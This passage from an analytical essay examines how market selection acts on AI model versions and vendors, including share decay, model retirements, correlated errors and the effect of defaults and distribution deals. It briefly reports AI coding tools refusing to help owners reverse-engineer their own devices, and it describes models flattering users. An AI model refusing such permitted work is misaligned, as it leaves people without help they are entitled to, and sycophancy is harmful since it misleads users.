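ds/dt = s × θ × (growth in its own capability − average growth in capability)

This has the same form as the replicator equation, with capability growth (multiplied by θ) in place of fitness. A version's weights are fixed, so its capability cannot grow, and its share must fall for as long as vendors keep releasing better alternatives. The paper calls this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

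On OpenRouter, capability at the frontier grew by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and a typical frontier version had 1.6% of the market. The rate of loss should then be:

2.74 × 1.03 × (1 − 0.016) ≈ 2.78 a year

At this rate, a share falls to e^(−2.78), or about 6%, of its original size in a year. Zhang and colleagues measured the losses to other products directly, without using θ or the growth of capability, and got a rate of 2.56 per year, which leaves about 8%.

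The OpenRouter model only partly resembles the replicator equation. In Nelson and Winter's model, a mill keeps growing as long as its costs stay below its rivals', whereas in the OpenRouter model a better version wins a larger share and then stops growing. Half of this adjustment happens in about five and a half weeks. Once buyers have moved, only a further improvement can win more of them, and a vendor can supply one by releasing another version.

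### Who takes the lost share

Zhang and colleagues also worked out which products gained the share that a version lost. A version's share could fall because it had become less appealing or because its alternatives had become more appealing. To separate the two, they used versions at least 26 weeks old as a baseline, assuming that the appeal of those versions stays constant as long as their prices do.

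In the first year, newer versions from rival vendors accounted for 84% of the loss. The vendor's own newer versions accounted for 14%, and price cuts on older versions for almost none. The result rests on only 28 frontier versions, and resampling them gives a range of 63–112% for the rivals' part, which can exceed 100% because a version may become more appealing at the same time. If the yardstick includes only versions at least a year old, the rivals' part falls to 53%, though the early data contain few such versions.

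Fradkin's evidence seems to contradict this. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, while usage of rival versions did not obviously change. Zhang and colleagues found the same shift, with the older version losing three quarters of its share of revenue within four weeks. But this was one release followed for a few weeks, and a frontier version competes with dozens of comparable rivals over its life. Fradkin also found that two new versions of Gemini mostly expanded the market instead of taking usage from the versions he compared them with.

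Buyers may also prefer to stay with a vendor whose tools they know. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for this, the share of the loss going to the vendor's own newer versions rose to about 36%, while rivals still took 79%. (The total again exceeds 100%, for the same reason.) Loyalty to a vendor is probably real, but rivals cause most of the loss whether or not the estimate allows for it.

The speed also depends on what buyers use the version for:

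| Use | Share of classified usage | Time for a frontier version to lose half its share | Effect of one standard deviation more capability on usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | × 21 |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks | × 8 |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks | × 6 |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | × 9 |
| Translation | 1% | no decline | × 6 |
| Health | 1% | 38 weeks | × 5 |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 weeks | × 1.7 |

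Programmers respond most strongly to capability, and versions lose share fastest in programming. Across the twelve uses that OpenRouter tracks, the formula predicts the rate of decline well on average. It fails for translation, where it predicts a clear decline but the data show none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that translators adopt new versions slowly, and that this late adoption hides the decline.

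A version could also lose share because the applications that use it become less popular. Zhang and colleagues examined 277 applications and found that the whole decline came from individual applications replacing old versions with new ones. Applications that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest. Selection therefore acted on the versions themselves. It was also fast, as a new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used versions within a week of reaching OpenRouter.

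OpenRouter's users are probably some of the most mobile buyers in the industry. They come to it because they want to be able to switch, which only requires changing one string of text. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably move more slowly, as VentureBeat's survey suggests. They also exclude the vendors' own products, such as ChatGPT. A version may lose its users at least as fast there, because the vendor usually moves everyone to the new version on the day it comes out, but the vendor makes that choice, so it isn't market selection.

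### What a new version inherits

Vendors hold their market positions much longer than their versions do. On OpenRouter, Anthropic earned the most revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, with a share that ranged from a third to two thirds, but none of its versions held its position for long. Of the 30 frontier versions released in that period, eight were Anthropic's. The median one came out a week after a rival's.

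Rivals can take most of the business that each version loses without driving its vendor out of the market, because the vendor's next version can win business from them. For example, OpenAI's new version takes customers from Anthropic's old one, and then Anthropic's next version takes customers from OpenAI.

The vendor with the most customers does not always have the best-selling version. In July 2026, 43.5% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 23% of all spending on AI usage, while Anthropic's Fable 5 took 11.4% (方, 2026, *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成*). Kitson reports that Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, thought Fable's price and strict data storage rules had held it back.

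A vendor keeps its training data, methods, computers and most of its staff from one version to the next, and it may build several versions from one pretrained network. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how long the resulting advantage lasts. They found 47 months in which a vendor's own release moved it well ahead of the average of the five leading vendors. The lead averaged 0.51 standard deviations at first, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year.

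After a year, a vendor keeps about two fifths of its lead in capability, while a frontier version keeps about 4% of its share of revenue. The first figure is rough, because the data fit both a lead that hardly shrinks and one that mostly disappears. The vendor's gain in revenue showed no measurable decline over the year, but that estimate is even less certain.

These measurements cover only capability. Nobody has shown that a version's tone, honesty or habit of flattering users passes to its successor as reliably. Vendors can measure capability and work hard to preserve it, but a manner that users like may disappear because nobody was tracking it.

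### Investors as a shield

A vendor can stay in business while spending more than its customers pay it. In 2025, Anthropic made an operating loss of more than $8 billion while its revenue rose twelvefold, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports a total loss of $42 billion for the year, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge.

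Such charges make the headline figures a poor measure of how much help a vendor needs. Anthropic's full prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). But this loss arose because the company's shares rose in value, which increased the value of notes it had issued to investors (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

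Zhang and colleagues offer a better test, which is whether customers pay enough to replace the value that versions lose. They estimate that in 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned enough to do this after paying for the computing used to serve its customers, even before staff costs. If all of their research computing went into versions, OpenAI fell short by $3.2 billion and Anthropic by $1.6 billion. The result depends on some uncertain accounting choices, and OpenAI would have had a small surplus without the cost of serving free users. Still, investors seem to have paid for part of the competition between versions.

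This funding can also last a long time. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, enough to cover operating losses at the 2025 level for about 16 years. But Dina reports $518 billion in computing commitments that Anthropic largely cannot cancel, and a vendor with such large fixed bills could get into trouble quickly if its sales fell.

However, Anthropic was the fastest-growing of the large vendors, so investors have not been protecting a failing company. Their money paid for the chips and training that let it expand, which makes selection stronger. Investors would weaken selection if they kept funding a vendor whose versions had stopped selling, as mistaken investors do in Blume and Easley's models.

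### When a vendor withdraws a version

A version disappears for good when its vendor stops running it. Zhang and colleagues found that vendors withdraw a version from their APIs after a median of 16 months. Vendors mostly retire versions that buyers on OpenRouter have already abandoned. They give notice after about 11 months, when a version's share on OpenRouter is only 2.5% of its peak and it has already earned 88% of all it ever will there.

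OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer product, ChatGPT, in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company brought it back within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. When OpenAI (2026) announced the model's final retirement, it said some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that others had grown attached to the version, which was known for its people-pleasing style.

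OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available through the API. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on any given day. Most users could not have chosen it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, so the low figure is not clear evidence that the market rejected it. Campaigners organized against the decision, which the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called a "calculated breach of trust". Some users tried to build their own replacements (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

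OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o partly by pointing to improvements in GPT-5.1. It then removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after removing GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

The protests affected OpenAI faster than lost sales could have, and within a day the company reversed its first decision to retire GPT-4o. But they only delayed the model's retirement. Users could not keep GPT-4o running themselves, the way apple growers can keep grafting an old variety regardless of what the nursery wants, because OpenAI did not release the weights.

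### Which level fits best?

Selection needs variation, retention and differential growth, and versions meet all three conditions very well while they are on sale. Hundreds of them compete, the weights of each stay fixed, and some grow far faster than others. But a version that sells twice as well as another does not have twice as many successors. Its vendor replaces it within a year or two and decides what the next one is like. Selection among versions can therefore be very strong without changing the market for long.

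Models, in the sense of product lines, add little to this. A line such as Claude Sonnet keeps its name and roughly its place in the vendor's range, and Fradkin's data suggest that some buyers follow it from one version to the next. But the vendor owns the data and methods behind the line, can use them in its other lines, and can drop the name at any time.

Vendors fit the conditions for selection best over longer periods, because they last and their new versions inherit much of what made the old ones successful. But they offer little variation, since only three had more than 5% of revenue on OpenRouter in the last year of detailed data. With so few candidates, luck can easily decide which one grows.

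The small changes in vendors' shares also understate the competitive pressure on vendors. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, a leading vendor that stopped releasing new versions would lose about 87% of its share within a year. Vendors know this and keep releasing new versions, so the pressure mostly leads to improvement within vendors, which the Price equation does not count as selection between them.

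Over the years, selection can therefore build up only the traits that belong to the vendor. If one training run happens to produce an unusually honest or flattering version, that trait will probably disappear with the version unless the vendor reproduces it. But a vendor's usual way of training, such as how much weight it gives to users' ratings, affects every version it makes and spreads whenever the vendor grows.

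## Do leading AI models differ enough for buyers to choose between them?

A vendor's way of training can spread through the market only if its rivals train differently. Customers' choices can raise the market's average quality only to that of the best model on sale. If four vendors each had a quarter of the market, and their models praised bad work 58%, 60%, 61% and 63% of the time, the average would be 60.5%. Moving every customer to the least flattering model would lower that rate by only 2.5 percentage points. With rates of 20%, 50%, 80% and 92%, the average would be the same, but the same move would lower it by 40.5 points. Narrow differences also make selection slow, since by Fisher's theorem the speed of selection depends on the square of the differences.

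### How close the leaders are

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the October 2026 scores in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 169, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 166. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the three-point gap between the highest and lowest of these scores equals about 11 weeks of progress. The gap may not be real, because the 90% confidence intervals for the leading models of summer 2026 were about six points wide.

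The leading models remained just as close after new releases in November. GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index and was three points behind it on the index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

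Small capability gaps between the leading models can still affect which one buyers choose, because buyers respond strongly to capability. If a year of progress on Epoch's index equals the 1.03 standard deviations of yearly progress on OpenRouter, a three-point lead is about 0.22 standard deviations. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, a version with that lead should get about 1.8 times as much use as one without it at the same price (e^(2.74 × 0.22)), though this conversion is rough.

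### One ranking or several?

Scores on different tests mostly rise and fall together. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied principal component analysis to the scores of leading model versions and found that a single weighted sum of the scores accounted for 79.4% of the variation between versions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 versions and ten tests, and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Buyers with different needs will therefore tend to rank versions in much the same order.

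Including old versions makes this agreement look stronger than it is for the models today's buyers compare. As Epoch AI points out, versions released years apart differ on almost any task, but few buyers are choosing between GPT-4 and GPT-6. Even if one factor accounts for 79.4% of the variance, the remaining variation has a standard deviation about half as large as that factor's (√(20.6/79.4) ≈ 0.51). Some of the remaining variation is noise in the tests, but when models are nearly equal in general ability, specialities make up much of the difference left for buyers to consider.

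A programmer and a mathematician could reasonably buy from different vendors. Lee's early estimate in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on a set of 206 professional tasks but still called it bad at software engineering.

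Price varies much more than ability. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task.

### Similar answers and similar mistakes

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested 25 model versions on 100 requests with no right answer, where one would most expect variety. The requests were based on what people had typed into a chatbot, and each version answered every request 50 times. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which gave a similarity score for any two answers, with 1 meaning the same. Answers to the same request from different versions scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, depending on the pair of versions. Random pairs of answers, mostly to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When describing a range of iPhone cases, China's DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's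 GPT-4o used some of the same phrases.

But two answers to the same request are bound to be similar, because they are about the same thing. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level meant to indicate convergence. The pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect is real. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected metaphors about time from 15 newer model versions made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. However, time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and they had no human answers for comparison.

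AI models often make the same mistakes, which should concern buyers more than their use of the same metaphors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

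More accurate versions had more similar errors, even when they came from different vendors. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a vendor raised a pair's agreement by only about 2 percentage points. If both versions were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by 13.5 points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable versions make more similar mistakes. Its measure corrects for accuracy, because two versions that are each right 90% of the time must give the same answer to at least 80% of the questions. It also uses the probability a version assigns to each option, not just its final choice.

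Part of this pattern may come from the questions themselves. Accurate versions get the easy questions right, so the ones they miss are more likely to have a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Unless the key is wrong, a buyer who relies on the answers is still misled.

Consulting several model versions does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), versions that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 versions was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single version was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so the versions did differ, but someone who did not know the law could not tell which one was right.

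### Why vendors make similar products

Vendors train their models on much the same public text, using broadly the same methods, and researchers who change employers take what they know with them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data pipelines and text written by other AI systems may explain why the models give similar answers. Some of that text gets into the training data by accident, but a vendor can also train on a rival's outputs deliberately, in which case its model picks up the rival's mistakes along with its skills. Outsiders cannot say how much each of these causes contributes, because vendors keep most details of their training private.

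Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from another vendor, Writer, both missed about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. That overlap is hard to explain by coincidence, but the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

The market also encourages vendors to copy each other. If programmers bring in most of the revenue, every vendor has a reason to train its models for programming, and when a feature sells well for one vendor, others soon add it. This imitation spreads the trait but slows selection on it, because vendors then differ less in it.

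### Does competition create variety?

Customers sometimes lose by using the same AI system as everyone else. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, tested this with the word game Scattergories, in which players name things that begin with a given letter and score only for answers nobody else gives. A system that always offers "apple" as a fruit beginning with A gives a correct answer but scores nothing once every player uses it. Raghavan concluded that competition between users can select for diverse systems, so uniformity is unlikely to last. This is plausible for advertising slogans but less convincing for software, where two companies can both use the same correct fix.

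Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, are less optimistic. In their model, platforms license a version from a vendor and compete for users, who go wherever the quality is best for them. One of their examples has two platforms, two versions and two equally large groups of users, who could be programmers and writers:

| | Quality for programmers | Quality for writers |
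|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Version 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Each platform does best by offering a different version. Programmers get 0.90 and writers get 0.80, an average of 0.85.

Wei and colleagues then show that adding a third version can reduce the average to 0.84. This happens if the new version scores 0.91 for programmers and 0.77 for writers. If one platform offers it, that platform wins all the programmers. The other could keep the writers by offering version 2, which would be worth 0.40 (half the users times 0.80). But if it also offers the new version, it gets half of each group, which is worth 0.42. Both platforms therefore offer the new version, and the writers lose the one that suited them best.

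A large majority of similar users can also eliminate variety. If 80% of the users in the original example were programmers, both platforms would offer version 1 and the writers would be left with 0.35. This is a concern for AI because engineering teams account for most of the spending by the largest customers in Ramp's data. However, the model leaves out price and multihoming, which would both make it easier for a specialist to survive.

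### Where vendors behave differently

Models from different vendors have differed in some behaviour that matters for safety. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. In a test of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic's models to help with harmful requests. The vendors differed less in sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Every model tested except o3 showed some of it.

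Buyers could therefore choose between a cautious version and a more obliging one, but both vendors have since replaced the versions tested, and behaviour can change considerably between versions. Buyers can miss such changes if they look only at overall scores. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' overall index, but 14 points lower on one of Artificial Analysis' programming tests, because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

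Vendors can also converge on what their AI systems refuse to do. *Claude and Codex refusals reshape who can repair devices* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming tools both began refusing to help people reverse-engineer devices they owned. A customer who left one vendor over this would have faced the same refusal from the other.

### When every vendor has the same flaw

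Flaws with a common cause are much more likely to affect the whole market. Suppose each of four vendors has a one in five chance of training a certain flaw into its models. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all four have the flaw is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If the flaw comes from a method they all use, the chance is 20%.

Selection, however strong, cannot remove a fault that every version has. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 versions tested got the same 160 problems wrong, out of more than 12,000. Switching between these versions would not have helped a customer with those problems.

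Kim and colleagues simulated how shared judgements could affect job applicants. Each of 20 employers picked an AI system at random to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job, but applying to another employer would not have helped anyone the systems misjudged in the same way.

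The market can select most easily on price and specialities, where models differ widely and buyers can measure the differences. It can also select on general capability, because buyers respond to small leads, and on how readily a model refuses, as long as vendors' rules differ. It is much less able to select against mistakes that accurate models share, or against flattery, because nearly all models flatter their users. One vendor could train a model that flatters less, but that model would spread only if customers noticed the difference and preferred it.

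## How far do bundling, defaults and distribution deals weaken selection on quality?

A vendor can gain market share because people prefer its product or because the product is already on their phone. Both count as selection, since both change which products sell, but only the first rewards quality. Several large AI vendors also own an operating system, an office suite or a messaging service, so much of their growth could come from distribution.

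Suppose a vendor's growth rate is the sum of two parts:

growth = quality part + distribution part

The quality part is the growth the vendor would get if every customer compared the products and took the one they liked best. If the two parts are unrelated across vendors, the fraction of an unusually high growth rate that we should credit to quality is:

variance of quality part / (variance of quality part + variance of distribution part)

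Suppose the quality and distribution parts of a vendor's growth each have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points a year. The fraction of above-average growth we should attribute to quality is then 100/(100 + 100), or a half, so if a vendor grows 30 points faster than average, our best guess is that 15 of those points come from quality. If the distribution part has a standard deviation of 30 points instead, the fraction is 100/(100 + 900), or a tenth, and our best guess falls to 3 points. Growth then provides only about 0.08 bits of information about quality, compared with 0.5 before.

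Distribution advantages make growth a poor guide to quality, but they do not necessarily slow selection. If distribution helps good and bad products equally, the covariance of quality and growth stays the same, so average quality rises just as fast. But with only a few vendors, a poor product can easily have the best distribution. If one of two vendors gains 10 points a year from quality and its rival gains 30 from distribution, the worse product takes over. Selection also slows if a default stops customers from comparing products. If a third of customers never reconsider the product they started with, quality can influence only the choices of the other two thirds.

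### An experiment with search engines

The best evidence on defaults comes from web search. Google handles about 90% of the world's searches and pays $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested how much the default matters. In spring 2024 they recruited American desktop users, nearly all of whom used Google, and recorded their searches for two months with a browser extension. The final sample had 1,461 people. The researchers assigned the Google users to groups at random:

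| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | about 1% |
| Active Choice | Asked people to choose a default search engine and showed them how to set it | 2.5% |
| Switch Bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 22% |
| Default Change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | about 40% |

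Hardly anyone in the Active Choice group moved to Bing once the researchers removed the nuisance of switching, so that nuisance doesn't seem to be what keeps people on Google. They stayed because most of them thought Google was better, but many had never given Bing a proper trial. Of the Google users offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% switched, and a third of those who switched stayed with Bing when the researchers asked them to choose again. In an exit survey, two thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected. Allcott and colleagues conclude that Google's default works mainly by keeping people from ever trying the alternative.

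Inattention also keeps people on a default. The Default Change group had less experience of Bing than the Switch Bonus group, but received no reminder to choose again. Among people who took the money, 46% of the Default Change group's searches were still on Bing after two months, compared with 35% in the Switch Bonus group. Of the Default Change members asked why they had stayed, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep using Bing.

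Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model of the share that goes to the search engine that is not the default:

share = (1 − fraction who never pay attention) × (fraction of the rest who expect it to be better by more than the cost of switching)

An estimated 34% of users never pay attention to their choice of search engine, and the estimated cost of switching is negligible. Without inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality, Bing's share of the American desktop market would rise from 11% to 24%. Google would still have about three quarters of the market, so the default enlarges Google's lead but doesn't explain most of it.

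The researchers also tested how users respond to quality. For some of the people they paid to use Bing, they secretly reversed the order of the results on each page, putting the best links last. These users noticed, and rated Bing lower than other people did. Yet Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be chance, although the data are consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. By contrast, programmers on OpenRouter use a version about 21 times as much if it is one standard deviation more capable.

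AI assistants may resemble either case. People usually open an AI app on purpose, which gives them a chance to pick another one, whereas a browser sends whatever they type in its address bar to the default search engine. An assistant built into a phone or a word processor is more like the address bar. The experiment covered only desktop computers, and its participants were younger and better educated than the average American, so defaults may be stronger elsewhere.

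### Copilot and Gemini

Microsoft sells Copilot, its AI assistant, as part of the Microsoft 365 office suite. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that a new licence called E7 combines Copilot with security software, tools for managing AI agents and everything in a cheaper package. It has millions of paid seats. A company that buys E7 for the security software also gets Copilot, so a paid seat is weak evidence that anyone prefers Copilot to its rivals.

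Daily use is better evidence. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that Copilot's daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, but it did not disclose how many there were. The number of customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats had also grown more than eightfold, and giving more employees Copilot should raise daily use even if its quality stays the same. To separate the effect of quality from that of wider distribution, we would need to know how often the average employee with a seat uses Copilot and how often the same employee uses a rival.

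Microsoft is also moving towards charging for use. It set 1 December 2026 as the date to turn on usage-based billing by default for small businesses' Copilot licences, with a spending limit that customers can lower to zero. Revenue from usage should follow quality more closely than revenue from seats, because customers can stop using an unhelpful tool long before its licence expires.

Google can reach people through Android, its phone software, and Workspace, the office suite in which it bundles Gemini. In October 2026, PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* reported that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Meanwhile, Google's share of business spending on APIs fell from 21% to 9%, according to Menlo Ventures' figures. Developers who buy through an API usually compare versions and can see what each costs,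 while many consumers use whatever is already on their phone. We would expect this contrast if quality matters more to developers and distribution matters more to consumers.

This evidence is only suggestive, however. The app's audience grew by 54%, which is a gain in share only if the rest of the consumer market grew more slowly. Google's API sales probably more than doubled over about the same period, so the business that lost share may have grown faster than the app. The app's audience also includes people who open Gemini only once a month. And consumers may want different things than programmers do, in which case Gemini could be winning them on quality. An experiment like the one with Bing could settle the matter by randomly assigning people phones with different preinstalled assistants.

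### Shutting rivals out of WhatsApp

Meta went further than setting a default. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), other companies could offer their AI assistants inside WhatsApp until October 2025, using the software connection that lets businesses message their customers. Meta then banned rival general-purpose assistants from it, leaving only Meta AI. With one assistant to choose from, users exert zero bits of selection within WhatsApp, regardless of its quality.

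Italy's competition authority acted first, imposing interim measures in December 2025 after naming ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and a smaller assistant called Luzia among the affected products, according to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*. Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta let rivals back in for a fee in March 2026 and offered them a free month in May. The Commission decided that the fee amounted to another ban, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. This was only the second time it had used this emergency power under its current rules.

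The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029 (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta said it would appeal and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for.

MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that Meta also argued its rivals did not need WhatsApp. The argument is reasonable, since anyone can install ChatGPT separately, but the Commission rejected it. The search experiment partly supports the Commission. People often learn how good a product is only by using it, and an assistant inside WhatsApp can reach people who would never have looked for one.

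### What the American courts have changed

In 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Judge Amit Mehta decided on the remedies in September 2025 and extended them to Gemini, to stop Google from using its dominance in search to dominate AI as well. Google may not sign exclusive deals to distribute the Gemini app, require phone makers to install Gemini in return for a licence to its app store, or make payments conditional on keeping Gemini on a device for more than a year. It may still pay to have Gemini preinstalled or displayed prominently.

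Both sides have appealed. The federal and state enforcers want to stop Google from sharing its search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' warning that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Google has asked the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that it competed on the merits (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). Both sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

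Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that the remedies are too mild for the offence. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. However, the tougher remedies have costs of their own. Allcott and colleagues used their model to predict what several policies would do in the American desktop market:

- A choice screen when people first install Chrome would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points.
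- Making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 points. But it would cost users the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many who strongly prefer Google would stay with Bing.
- Making Bing the default at first, and showing a choice screen later, would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

Mehta also ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. Allcott and colleagues estimate, more speculatively, that having Google's data would raise the rate at which users click on Bing's results only slightly, from 23.5% to 24.8%.

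If people choose AI assistants the way they choose search engines, a rule that merely allows them to pick a rival will have little effect, but having them use a rival for a few weeks before they choose could have a large one. The ban on exclusive deals helps only if phone makers install other assistants alongside Gemini.

### When a distributor chooses for its users

Defaults don't always keep users. Most people in the Default Change group who took the money had gone back to Google within two months, although staying with Bing required no effort. Microsoft makes Bing the default in Edge, the browser that comes with Windows, yet over 95% of the participants used Chrome, which most of them had probably installed themselves. About a quarter of the few who used Edge had switched its search engine to Google. But the participants mostly used their own computers, and an employee whose company has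 chosen Copilot may be less free to switch.

A distributor may also care about quality. A poor assistant, for example, makes Apple's phones less attractive. In a joint statement with Google in January 2026, Apple said that it had evaluated the alternatives and found Google's technology the most capable foundation for its own AI. Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, therefore runs on Gemini models but is not the Gemini product (Lovejoy, 2026, *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*). Price and the companies' existing search deal may also have influenced Apple, so the statement doesn't prove that it chose purely on quality.

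Apple can test several vendors' models on thousands of questions, which few of its customers would do, so it may judge quality more accurately than they would. But its decision applies to everyone who uses Siri, so any mistake affects them all at once. Customers who dislike the result will probably blame Siri rather than Gemini, and Google loses the business only if Apple changes supplier.

Apple's customers have some choice. *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026) reports that Apple's new Siri app starts with Siri but lets people change to ChatGPT at any time. In September, code in iOS 27 suggested they might also be able to replace Siri AI with Claude or ChatGPT, according to Lovejoy's *iOS 27 code shows you may be able to replace Siri AI* (2026). The Active Choice group's behaviour suggests that few people will switch unless something first prompts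 them to try another assistant.

Rivals can also compete for a default when the contract comes up for renewal, and Mehta's one-year limit makes renewals more frequent. But an auction for a default selects on profitability, as the market for ready-mixed concrete does, so the best product does not necessarily win. A vendor that earns $10 a year from each user can outbid one that earns $8, even if users prefer the second vendor's assistant.

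Running costs can also lead a distributor to choose a lower-quality system. Suppose one version of a system handles 95% of requests well and costs three cents a request, while another handles 93% well and costs one cent. For every hundred requests, the cheaper version saves $2 and produces two more bad answers. A distributor that charges a fixed subscription will use the cheaper version unless the two extra bad answers would lose it more than $2 in future business. Users who cannot recognise a bad answer will not leave because of it, so the distributor has less reason to avoid it.

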